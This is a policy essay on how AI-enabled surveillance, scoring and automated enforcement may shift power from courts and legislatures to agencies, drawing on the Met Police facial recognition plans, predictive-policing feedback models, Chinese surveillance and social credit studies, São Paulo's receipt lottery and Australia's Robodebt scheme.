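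Faced with a £260 million budget shortfall, London's Metropolitan Police planned in July 2025 to lose 1,400 officers and 300 other staff. At the same time, it planned to increase live facial recognition deployments from four a week over two days to as many as ten over five days, Computer Weekly's *Met Police to double facial recognition use amid budget cuts* reported. The commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, described the force as getting "smaller but more capable", according to Biometric Update's *London police can use live facial recognition 10 times a week*.

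Nobody can work out e from these numbers without knowing the cost of a deployment, and the technology did not cause the shortfall. London would count against premise 2 if the premise covered only money and staff. But the force planned to scan more faces with fewer people, and scanning matters at least as much as payroll to the balance of power between institutions.

### The urn model

Data can attract more data in a way that money can't, because an agency finds things only where it looks. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model of drawing coloured balls from an urn to work out how far this can go.

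Suppose a police force has one officer, two districts, A and B, and an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a crime recorded in A, and each black ball for a crime recorded in B. Every morning the force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour. A district with more recorded crime therefore gets more patrols, which is roughly what forecasting software is designed to achieve.

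Suppose first that the officer is equally likely to find a crime in either district. The fair result is an even split of patrols, but the urn doesn't generally reach it. The long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one of each, every split from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If it starts with three red balls and one black, district A ends up with three quarters of the patrols on average, although the districts are identical. The force never corrects its first impression, because it learns too little about the district it patrols less.

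With unequal crime rates the result is more extreme. Let x be A's current share of the balls, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each district. The probability that the next recorded crime comes from A is

xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B)

Suppose λ_A is 10 per cent, λ_B is 11 per cent and the urn starts evenly balanced. The formula gives 47.6 per cent, slightly less than A's present share of 50 per cent, so new balls tend to lower A's share. As the share falls, the formula gives a still lower number. This tendency stops only when A's share reaches zero. Ensign and colleagues proved that this happens with probability 1, so the district with one tenth more crime eventually gets every patrol.

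The process can take a very long time to reach the outcome identified in the proof, though. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, a typical run with these rates would still send only about 60 per cent of patrols to B after more than 16,000 recorded crimes. A real police force would probably change its software, its boundaries or its chief long before the process reached that outcome.

Patrols concentrate in one area faster when crime rates differ more between areas and when the software relies on more recent data. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates and deleting older data at random to imitate software that relies on recent records. The simulation ended up sending all patrols to the area with the higher rate, although the true rates would have justified sending only 56.7 per cent of them there.

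So far the urn has contained only crimes that officers discover themselves. Residents also report crimes, regardless of where officers are patrolling. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60 per cent of patrols in the long run. That removes most of the error, since the area should have 57 per cent. This result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which they don't.

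A police force can also correct the data. If officers spend 90 per cent of their time in one of two districts, the force can discard 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in the other. The remaining records then reflect crime levels rather than patrol time. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the records this way before giving them to a version of PredPol, its forecasts still fluctuated, but around the correct rate. A force could use the filter with software it had bought, because the filter requires no access to the software's internal workings. However, the method requires discovered crimes to track actual crimes, which they may not do if officers search some people more readily than others.

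The model's proofs are about patrols, so applying it to institutional budgets is an analogy. But a similar loop could arise if a legislature funded institutions according to their recorded successes and institutions needed funds to record any. The police would get money for analysts, whose figures would justify hiring more. An ombudsman who couldn't afford an analyst would have no figures to show, however useful the office was. The funding gap could widen even if no legislator preferred the police.

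The analogy fails where legislators know things that aren't in the figures. They don't decide by tossing a weighted coin each year, and the law may require them to fund the courts whatever the record looks like. Lawyers and litigants also complain about delays without needing a grant. Their complaints resemble residents' crime reports in the urn, and judging by the Oakland numbers, such independent information could remove much of the distortion if legislators gave it real weight. As a rough counterpart to the filter, a legislature could compare each institution's achievements with its budget instead of comparing totals.

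### Surveillance and spending in China

The best evidence on actual spending comes from two studies of Chinese local government. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) examined the Golden Shield Project, a national police system whose first phase linked population databases, identity checks at hotels and stations, and internet monitoring. If a blacklisted person booked a train to Beijing to deliver a petition, for example, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey.

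In 2006 the public security ministry gave awards to about 40 prefectures (areas that each contain several counties) for completing the first phase, which about 280 others finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups, using records for about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. Public security spending rose 11.6 per cent more where the system was complete. A second method, which accounts for each county's spending the year before, gave 3.6 per cent, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. A third method, which put more weight on comparison counties with similar earlier trends, gave 6.9 per cent.

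The central government paid for most of the new system, so that bill does not fully explain the increase. Local governments also spent more on the police work around it. Over the same period, their annual security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more per county than elsewhere. Their welfare and agricultural spending still grew, but by about 31 million and 10 million yuan less per county than elsewhere, respectively.

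Xu argues that this was more than a transfer of money to security, since the combined shortfall in other spending was about 60 per cent larger than the extra spending on security. In Xu's theory, a dictator who can't tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to buy general goodwill with welfare. Once surveillance identifies the opponents, arresting them is cheaper. Results from a later phase of the project, built around street cameras, fit this theory. Recorded political detentions nearly doubled in counties with the cameras relative to other counties, from a low average of about 0.13 per county per year, although the gap had closed by 2017.

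The spending data broadly support premise 2, but they can't show that money moved from judges to police. China's local security budgets combine the police, prosecutors and courts in one figure, so a county could have produced the same result by hiring judges. The 2005 system was also mostly databases and keyword searches, with little that people would now call AI.

For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched almost three million government purchasing contracts with China's facial recognition companies, and collected news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), police purchases of facial recognition technology rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter.

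Some other factor, such as a local economic boom, could have caused both the unrest and the police purchases. To address this, the researchers used weather data, because a thunderstorm can stop a protest but is unlikely to have much other effect on a police department's software contracts. They used a statistical procedure to choose the best predictors of unrest from 18 kinds of weather data and from whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. When they counted only the unrest that these conditions predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at just under 0.40 standard deviations.

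The study also tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Weather that usually encourages unrest had a quarter less effect where the police already owned one standard deviation more facial recognition. It had half the effect where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.

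The camera result most clearly supports the idea that having data leads agencies to request more. Footage apparently did little to prevent protest until software could search it, which gave the police a reason to want more footage. After unrest, they bought both cameras and software. The year after buying the software, they hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. The plan in London similarly combines wider reach with fewer recruits.

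The purchases also led the companies to develop more software. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half, and some were for commercial customers. More products and experience probably make the next purchase cheaper or better, which would lower P in the spending formula again.

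Beraja and colleagues found that police bought facial recognition after unrest, and that the technology then reduced unrest. They did not test whether the departments that suppressed protest best later received larger budgets. Funding may depend more on fear of unrest than on success in preventing it, in which case a department that prevents all protest may have trouble justifying another contract.

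### Do democracies respond the same way?

Xu's explanation for the slower growth in welfare is unlikely to apply easily to democracies. It depends on a ruler who doesn't know what citizens think, and Xu restricts it to stable dictatorships. Elected governments learn about discontent from newspapers, opposition parties and elections. If a government let pensions lag because it could identify the angriest pensioners, the others could still vote against it. Chinese county leaders also depend on their superiors for promotion, which is based heavily on local stability.

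Other findings depend less on the type of government. Software makes cameras more useful in any country, and any police department that buys it might need fewer patrol officers and more analysts. Elected officials also want to be seen acting after a riot, perhaps more than unelected ones do.

However, democracies have rolled back surveillance powers. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed secret government surveillance programmes. Two years later Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which Xu says significantly cut the government's sweeping collection of phone data. This change depended on a leak, because most citizens could not object to programmes they had never heard of.

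British police have openly expanded their use of facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, then advised forces to choose a matching threshold that catches as many real matches as possible while keeping false alerts acceptably low. The ruling changed the conditions of use, but police use kept growing. No Act of Parliament mentioned facial recognition when London was preparing its first fixed cameras, for a trial in Croydon, according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*.

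Parliament had therefore not widened any power because of the results. The police instead did more within existing law, which is easier than winning a vote and gives opponents no bill to defeat. After six months of using fixed cameras in Croydon, the Metropolitan Police planned to install them across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, despite growing pressure for regulation. Officers would monitor the cameras remotely and could move them as the locations of crime changed.

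The force's own policy limits the data it collects and keeps. Computer Weekly reports that officers draw up each list of wanted people less than 24 hours before a deployment and delete it immediately afterwards, and that the cameras run only while officers are present. But the force can loosen these limits by rewriting its policy until Parliament puts them into law.

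## Rewarding lawful conduct and the role of the courts

Governments can also use better records and software to reward people who obey the law. A conduct reward is a benefit the state gives a person or firm for a record of lawful behaviour. Examples include a tax discount for a shop with five years of honest returns and a shorter wait at customs for an importer with no violations. Pensions and housing benefit are not conduct rewards, because people receive them for being old or poor.

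States have seldom paid people just for obeying the law. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci write in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* (2013) that police officers "have guns in their pockets, not dollars or candy". If AI made it cheap enough to reward lawful conduct widely, agencies could influence behaviour by granting and withholding benefits in cases where they now have to bring a charge that a judge may reject.

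### Why punishment is usually cheaper

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci define a carrot as a payment to a citizen whom the state has checked and found in compliance, and a stick as a payment by a citizen whom the state has checked and found in violation.

A threat that works uses few resources, because the state doesn't have to carry it out and can repeat it the next day, whereas a reward is gone once the state has paid it. *Carrots, Sticks, and the Multiplication Effect* (De Geest, 2010) calls this reuse of threats the multiplication effect. The 2013 article gives the extreme example of a dictator who makes the whole world work for him with a single bullet, provided that people can't organise against him.

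Rewards also go to people who were never going to break the law. For example, paying everyone who refrains from hacking would mean paying millions of people who don't know how to hack.

Rewards work better than punishments when the state can't tell who is able to do what it wants. Suppose 100 people in a province of a million know something useful about a criminal organisation. Fining everyone who fails to come forward would punish 999,900 people who have nothing to tell, while a reward would attract the 100 who do without the state having to identify them first. Rewards are also fairer when the state needs a great deal from a few people, such as farmers whose land lies in the path of a motorway. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci find that legal systems use more rewards as work becomes more specialised. Ordinary obedience, such as filing a tax return, is close to the opposite case, because everyone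 knows they must do it and nearly everyone can.

### The cost of rewarding a million people

Suppose each of a million people will obey a rule if doing so makes them 50 better off, and checking one person costs 10. A 5 per cent chance of a 1,000 fine has an expected cost of 50, which is just enough to make them obey. The table compares this fine with three kinds of reward, assuming everyone obeys, and shows what happens if AI cuts the cost of a check to 0.10. All the numbers are invented.

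| Scheme | People checked | Checks at 10 each | Checks at 0.10 each | Net payments by the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a 1,000 fine | 50,000 | 500,000 | 5,000 | none |
| 50 for everyone who obeys | 1,000,000 | 10 million | 100,000 | 50 million |
| 5% chance of a 1,000 reward | 50,000 | 500,000 | 5,000 | 50 million |
| Fee rises by 50, with a 50 discount for obeying | 1,000,000 | 10 million | 100,000 | none |

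AI saves nearly ten million on the simple reward in the second row, but the 50 million remains. Paying by lottery doesn't reduce it either, and it adds a new unfairness, since 950,000 people obey and get nothing. (In De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci's model the 50 million would not count as a cost, because they assume that raising the tax to pay for it does no harm. A finance minister would probably disagree.)

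The scheme in the last row has no such cost, because the state charges everybody 50 more for, say, a driving licence and returns the money to drivers with clean records. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci exclude such entry fees from their analysis, but they use a building contract to show why the method works. A price of 100 with a penalty of 9 for lateness pays the builder the same as a price of 91 with a bonus of 9 for punctuality, as long as the customer always knows whether the work was late. If the customer finds out only some of the time, the two contracts expose different people to risk.

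Once the state can afford to check everyone, a fine and a lost discount have the same financial effect, though the law may still treat them very differently. A government could then choose whichever label brought less scrutiny. Parliament would usually have to approve the higher fee, but only once, while the agency would decide every year who got the discount.

Non-cash rewards can also be cheap. If a quicker permit is worth 50 to an applicant and costs the office 2 in extra handling, a million of them cost 2 million. But a place at the front of the queue is valuable only if other people are behind it. When everyone qualifies, the fast lane moves at the speed of the old queue, unless the office keeps a slow lane for anyone who doesn't qualify, which is effectively a punishment. Skipping an inspection, by contrast, saves time for both the firm and the inspector, however many firms qualify.

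AI can't turn a clean record into proof of good conduct. An inspector can show that a kitchen was dirty on Tuesday, but showing that it was clean all year would require watching it all year. As with arrest records, having no recorded violations may just mean that nobody looked. A firm could therefore collect its reward simply because its district is lightly inspected.

### Withholding a benefit instead of imposing a fine

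To punish someone, a state normally has to prove that the person committed an offence already defined in law, and give them access to a judge. Many countries let agencies impose smaller fines themselves, but people can usually challenge these in court. To give out benefits, an agency often needs only a budget and a policy, and it can withhold them without accusing anyone. If it leaves a shop off the list of recipients, an owner who objects may have to prove that the shop belongs there.

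Rewards would also make errors harder for courts to see. If software wrongly marks 1 per cent of the law-abiding people it checks as violators, the fine scheme bills 500 innocent people 1,000 each, while the reward schemes that check everyone deny 10,000 innocent people 50 each. The total loss is 500,000 either way, but someone is far more likely to hire a lawyer over 1,000 than over 50, and judges learn about an agency's mistakes mostly from the people who sue it.

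More use of rewards could therefore move influence from courts to administrators, which is the kind of resource shift described in premise 2. US agencies have had another reason to consider rewards since the Supreme Court decided *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the financial regulator seeks a civil penalty, while a company that does not get a faster permit has no comparable right.

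The number of court cases would fall less than this suggests, because most people already pay their parking fines without going to court. But officials would no longer face the possibility of an appeal, which gives them a reason to keep the photograph.

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci make a more basic objection. A person who turns down a reward is no worse off than before, whereas a ruler can use punishments, or "sticks", to take people's property or labour. They conclude that "only sticks can be abused". If so, a state that relied more on rewards would need less supervision by judges. Their conclusion holds when the reward adds to what people already have, but not for the driving licence, where the state first takes 50 from everyone, or for a bonus that a firm can't survive without because all its competitors receive it.

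### How far the law protects benefits

Charles Reich, a law professor at Yale, worried about dependence on the state long before AI. In his 1964 article "The New Property", he argued that licences, contracts, subsidies and welfare payments had become a large part of people's wealth, yet the law treated many of them as privileges that officials could take away. One of his examples was Ephram Nestor, an immigrant who had paid into the US pension system for years. The government deported him for having once belonged to the Communist Party and stopped his pension, and in 1960 the Supreme Court upheld the loss of the pension. Reich wanted the law to protect such benefits much as it protects land or savings.

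The Supreme Court partly agreed with Reich in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), and cited his work. It ruled that New York could not cut off people's welfare payments without first giving them a hearing. The state had to tell them the reasons, let them appear in person and question witnesses against them, and have someone impartial decide. For people already on welfare, this protection is almost as strong as the protection against a fine.

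Conduct rewards would often fall outside that protection. In 1972 the Court limited it to benefits that a person has a legitimate claim to under existing rules, which excludes benefits that officials are free to refuse. In 1976, in a case about disability payments, it held that a hearing after the payments stop can be enough, depending on what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and what better procedures would cost. Someone who loses a tax discount of 50 loses little, which weakens the case for an earlier hearing. The Court has also never settled whether people applying for a benefit have the same protection as those already receiving it, and a reward that people must earn again each year looks more like a series of applications.

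Other American rulings limit the conditions that governments can attach to benefits. California offered veterans a property tax exemption only if they swore that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force. In 1958 the Supreme Court struck down the procedure because it made the veterans prove that they did not advocate this. Courts could strike down a reward for good citizenship on similar grounds if it depended on protected speech, but a reward for filing taxes on time would not have this problem.

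European law protects benefits more evenly. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the right to a fair hearing to social insurance since 1986 and to welfare assistance since 1993. German administrative law protects people who relied in good faith on a benefit that officials later try to reclaim, and the principle of equal treatment generally requires an agency to follow its own past practice. But Germany also has the gap expected from the institutional argument, because the state needs a statute to interfere with someone's rights, while German courts have usually accepted a budget entry as a sufficient basis for a subsidy.

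A legislature can let courts supervise rewards for lawful conduct, as EU customs law shows. Importers and exporters without serious or repeated customs violations, who also meet some other conditions, can become authorised economic operators and face fewer checks at the border. The law sets out the conditions, lets a firm respond before the authorities refuse its application, and gives it a right of appeal.

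Rewards are harder for courts to review when they depend on a score. If a statute promises a discount to every firm with an A, a court can easily confirm that a firm got a B. But whether the firm deserved the B depends on what went into the score and how much weight each item had, and the agency may have decided both. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI to score people's social behaviour, including where the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated part of life. The ban covers only natural persons, so it doesn't apply to ratings of companies.

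### Social credit in China

China has no single national social credit score for every citizen, although foreign accounts have often described one. MS Advisory, a consultancy, reports only pilot schemes for individuals and says that policy work in 2026 mostly concerns companies. People in China also confuse parts of the system. *“信用中国”包治所有信用问题？* (2026), a Caixin column on whether the official website Credit China can cure every credit problem, criticises a popular video by Professor Li Daokui. The columnist says the video mixed up government compliance records, bank credit reports, court findings against people who ignore judgments, and ratings by internet platforms. People who can't tell these apart may go to the wrong office or pay a fraudster who promises to clean their record.

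Companies receive separate ratings from different authorities. CMS, an international law firm, explains that the tax authorities use five grades (A, B, M, C and D), while customs has three categories. Good ratings can bring faster approvals and easier access to loans and land. Authorities also keep "redlists" of well-behaved firms and blacklists of the others. A firm on the tax redlist loses its place there if it is put on the customs blacklist.

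Contrary to myth, China still has no single score for citizens, but its ratings of companies are becoming more unified. Backer (2026), in *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*, translates a plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in March 2026. The national planning agency will give companies an overall compliance grade from A to D. Ministries must take this grade into account in their own ratings, and may not give an A to a company with an overall D. They are also to vary inspections by grade and consider the grades when awarding subsidies and faster service.

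These schemes are very large. By June, the tax authorities had rated 54.67 million businesses in 2026, according to China Daily's *Market entities' credit performance up* (2026). About 7.88 million, or 14.4 per cent, had an A. Roughly 18.15 million businesses had taken steps to repair their records, but only 3.88 million of them got a better grade as a result. Handling 18 million repair requests or corrections would be a heavy load for any court system.

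China's rules also treat rewards and penalties differently, which is broadly consistent with the institutional argument. Backer (2025), in *中共中央办公厅国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见*, reproduces the policy that the Communist Party and the government issued in March 2025. The policy requires a basis in law or formal regulations for any penalty that reduces someone's rights or adds to their duties, and it puts all penalties on a centrally managed list. The paragraph on rewards has no such requirement. It calls for conveniences and discounts in public services for the trustworthy, and encourages internet platforms to offer their own rewards. Local governments may also rate individuals to help decide who should receive incentives, but they may not use private information or information unrelated to credit.

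A company that disputes its grade under the 2026 plan complains to the department that gave it. The plan bars officials from using grades to take away services that a company is entitled to by law, and it requires them to publish the rules. It mentions courts as a source of data on companies but not as a place to appeal. Chinese firms can sue agencies under a general law on administrative cases, but a firm graded B would have to persuade the judge that it had lost something it was entitled to.

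The legislature has had little part in this. The government published a draft social credit law for comment in November 2022, and NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not enacted in January 2026. Meanwhile, tens of millions of businesses have received grades under rules the executive wrote. This is good evidence that administrators can run a huge reward scheme without a general statute. But Chinese courts were not independent of the party before the scheme began, so it is poor evidence that rewards weaken courts.

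People can easily overestimate how much the system uses AI. The 2026 plan doesn't mention AI, and the 2025 policy names big data and blockchain. In *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, described social credit as the least digitised of the country's high-tech monitoring efforts. Backer expects software to do more of the collecting and scoring, some of it automatically. Backer also thinks the early hope of one connected system failed because officials fought over data, algorithms and punishments. Their rivalry has probably limited the system more than the software has.

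### Lottery tickets for receipts in São Paulo

São Paulo, Brazil's largest state, has run a reward scheme under an elected government since 2007. Shops evaded tax by not reporting sales, and customers had no reason to care whether they got a receipt. The programme, Nota Fiscal Paulista, gave customers a reason to want receipts. Naritomi (2019) studied it in *Consumers as Tax Auditors*, using the state's tax records.

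A shopper gives the cashier a taxpayer number, and the shop sends the receipt to the tax authority with that number on it. The shopper receives part of the tax the shop pays, worth about 1 per cent of the purchase on average. Shoppers who register online also receive a lottery ticket for every 50 dollars they spend. Each month the state gives out around 1.5 million prizes, mostly between 5 and 25 dollars. Shoppers can check online whether the shop reported the sale, and complain if it didn't.

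Naritomi estimated the effect by comparing retailers with wholesalers, who sell mainly to other businesses. Reported revenue in the two groups had moved together before the programme began. Over the next four years, the programme raised retailers' reported revenue by at least 21 per cent. Winning as little as 5 dollars made people ask for more receipts for at least six months, compared with people who had the same chance of winning but didn't. Shops reported 7 per cent more receipts and 3 per cent more revenue after a first complaint against them.

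The state paid out more than 1.1 billion dollars by the end of 2011, much of it for sales that shops would have reported anyway, which is the problem in the second row of the table. Naritomi estimates that retailers' tax liabilities rose by 25.9 per cent and that revenue after rewards rose by 9.3 per cent, which implies that rewards took about 13 per cent of the tax. If the state had paid out the full nominal rebate of 30 per cent, the same rise in tax would have left it with about 12 per cent less than before. A cap on rebates kept payouts lower, and forgetfulness probably did too. Over 40 million people had asked for receipts with their number more than once, but only 13 million had opened the online account they needed to collect.

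São Paulo's programme rewards shoppers for making shops obey the law, so it isn't quite a conduct reward, but it still counts against the strong version of the institutional argument. A formula sets the rebate and a lottery picks the prize winners, so no official decides who deserves a reward. Shops still face fines, and a customer who wants one imposed has to send in evidence. The rewards supported punishment and left the courts' role much the same. Italy, Portugal, South Korea and several other countries have similar programmes, though Naritomi notes that the evidence on whether they raise revenue is mixed.

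The programme used billing machines, a database and a lottery, and needed no AI. It gave the tax authority a new record of how much named people spent and in which shops, which they provided voluntarily in return for about 1 per cent back. During the study, the authority used only the total on each receipt, because shops had no standard product codes. Software that can interpret an entry such as "2 btl red wine" without a code would remove that obstacle.

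## When enforcement grows faster than the courts that review it

An agency can keep its rewards away from judges because few people sue over a small discount. It may also keep most of its fines and debt notices away from them just by issuing so many. Under premise 3, an institution that has gained from AI can come to act beyond the reach of the bodies that check it. It can do this without defying a court, by making many more decisions than the court can examine.

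### Ten times as many notices

Suppose an agency issues 10,000 penalty notices a year and people contest 20 per cent of them. Appeals go to a tribunal, which reviews officials' decisions less formally than a court does and can hear 2,500 cases a year. The agency then buys software that lets it issue ten times as many notices, with a lower error rate. All the numbers are invented.

| | Before | After |
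|---|---|---|
| Notices a year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Cases the tribunal can hear | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Backlog after one year | none | 17,500 |
| Error rate | 5% | 2% |
| Wrong notices | 500 | 2,000 |
| Wrong notices the tribunal corrects | 500 | 250 |

The last row assumes that everyone who gets a wrong notice contests it, and that the tribunal takes cases from the queue at random and always decides them correctly.

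By the end of the first year, 17,500 people are waiting, which is seven years' work for the tribunal, and the backlog grows by another 17,500 every year. The agency makes fewer mistakes per notice but sends out four times as many wrong notices. It would need an error rate of 0.5 per cent to get back to 500 wrong notices a year. The tribunal used to correct every error but now corrects one in eight. The share of appeals that succeed also drops from 25 to 10 per cent, so a legislator who judged the agency by its tribunal record would think it was doing better.

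The backlog would force a change long before anyone had waited seven years. The tribunal could shorten its hearings. If it has been giving each case two hours, it could hear all 20,000 by cutting that to fifteen minutes. That would leave time to check the name and date on a notice, but hardly any to ask how the software reached its answer.

Many people would also stop appealing. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of overturning a notice for 400 can expect to save 240 by appealing, so an appeal that costs 300 in fees and lost wages isn't worth making. If the share of people who appealed fell from 20 per cent to 2.5 per cent, the tribunal would have no backlog, and nothing in its statistics would look wrong.

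The legislature could instead let the agency impose penalties itself without going to a judge first, with an internal review and only a narrow right of appeal, as many countries already do for minor offences. In the United States, the *Jarkesy* ruling on jury trials limits this for some penalties.

Who benefits from a backlog of appeals depends on whether the agency can collect money before the tribunal rules. If it can, the delay mostly hurts the people appealing. If it has to wait, people have a good reason to appeal even when they have no case, and the agency will soon ask for more judges.

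The calculation also treats every appeal as a separate problem. When most of the wrong notices have the same cause, such as a misreading of the statute, one ruling can resolve all of those cases, and the tribunal doesn't need to grow. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of this because the same mistake affected hundreds of thousands of debts and tribunal members spotted it early.

### How Robodebt worked

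From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later investigated it. According to the overview of the commission's report, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the Department of Human Services had long compared the income that welfare recipients declared with what their employers told the tax office. Before the scheme, staff chose about 20,000 of the most suspicious files each year. An officer reviewed each one, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, got detailed pay records from the employer.

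Under Robodebt, people instead received a letter asking them to explain the difference online. If they confirmed the employer's figure, couldn't disprove it, or didn't reply, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as their income, a method called income averaging. But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people would get help when they needed it.

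A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stop work and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. Her employer would report A$13,000 for the tax year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$500 each, so she would appear to have hidden income in all 13 fortnights when she claimed. If the rules took away 50 cents of benefit for every dollar earned above A$150 (these figures are invented), she would seem to owe A$175 for each of those fortnights, or A$2,275 in total, when she actually owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the royal commission, writes on Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to have uneven incomes, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

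The government planned to look into 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending letters to 20,000 people a week, as many as its staff used to review in a year.

The planned savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact. Some had moved house since claiming, and others no longer had their payslips. The letters asked about earnings up to five years earlier, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. It could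 also add a 10 per cent penalty automatically, without evidence that the person had done anything wrong.

Robodebt was simple automation, not AI, and needed only a list of tax records and some division. It made the department much better at issuing notices but not at finding overpayments, most of which the commission thought the old manual reviews had probably already recovered. The website worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to answer enquiries, and the savings never reached the forecast. Robodebt is therefore evidence of what happens when an agency makes many more decisions and requires citizens to disprove them, though AI might do the same work far more accurately.

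The government still extended the scheme to five more years of records without properly evaluating the pilots. In 2016 parliament also removed a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, which the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended restoring. This partly supports premise 2, although the government gave the department more work based on forecast savings, before there were any actual savings.

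### What the tribunal and the ombudsman found

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which tribunal members questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 in which they accepted it. People who got a ruling on the point therefore won about four times in five.

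In March 2017 one member, Professor Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt and was unlawful. He had asked the department for its legal arguments and invited it to the hearing. The department sent a document that did not address whether averaging was lawful, and it sent nobody to the hearing. Its lawyers then decided they had no grounds to challenge the ruling.

The department obeyed the tribunal in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this because hearings at the tribunal's first level were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. A recipient in Perth had no way to learn that somebody in Sydney had won with the same argument. Kyrou notes that the department should have told the tribunal about Carney's decision in later cases but didn't. If the department had appealed, a higher level of the tribunal would usually have published its ruling.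 In May 2018 someone in the department advised against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

The secretary of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions. The royal commission found that nobody had told the secretary about the adverse ones. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch said 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person a year, and even with the staff's other work, reading them or at least sorting them by subject does not seem impossible.

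The department raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, and the tribunal took a position on averaging in about 545 decisions, or roughly one for every 800 people. Few people reached the tribunal, because they first had to work out what the department had done, and its notices did not explain how it had calculated the debt. Many paid instead of appealing. No seven-year queue formed, which matches the second outcome in the backlog example, where the tribunal keeps up with its cases and most of the errors never reach it.

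The Commonwealth Ombudsman could look beyond the individual cases that tribunal members saw, and in 2017 he investigated the whole scheme. He asked whether averaging was legal. Officials at Social Services gave him recent in-house advice that supported it as a last resort, but at first left out advice from 2014 that it might not be legal. When he pressed for the earlier advice, they supplied it but falsely said that the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. His report, to which Human Services staff had contributed heavily, did not address the legal question and concluded that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful, including against a Senate committee that had criticised the scheme.

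The Administrative Review Council might have connected the separate cases. It monitored how well the system for challenging official decisions was working, until the government stopped funding it in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt. Kyrou thinks the council would probably have publicly recommended ending the scheme once tribunal members began to rule against it. He does not suggest that the government stopped the funding to prevent this.

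### How Robodebt ended

In 2019 two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took their cases to the Federal Court, whose rulings are public. Government lawyers advised in March that the department had no legal basis for using averaging to prove Masterton's debt. The department recalculated her debt from other evidence instead of defending the method in court, and found that she owed nothing, hoping that this would end the case. It also asked the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income. The government settled Amato's case, and the court formally declared that the data were not enough. In November 2019 the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts on that basis alone.

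Two court cases had achieved what years of tribunal decisions had not. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the judge who approved the first settlement with recipients, in 2021. He blamed the government for the hardship, which he said it could have avoided by either following the tribunal decisions or appealing against them.

Carney's decision came 32 months before the minister's announcement. Delays of that length are common in litigation, but under the old system this one would have done much less harm. At 20,000 files a year, staff would have reviewed fewer than 90,000 between July 2015 and November 2019. Instead, the government wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people, according to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Beach also refers to many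 documented deaths connected with the debts.

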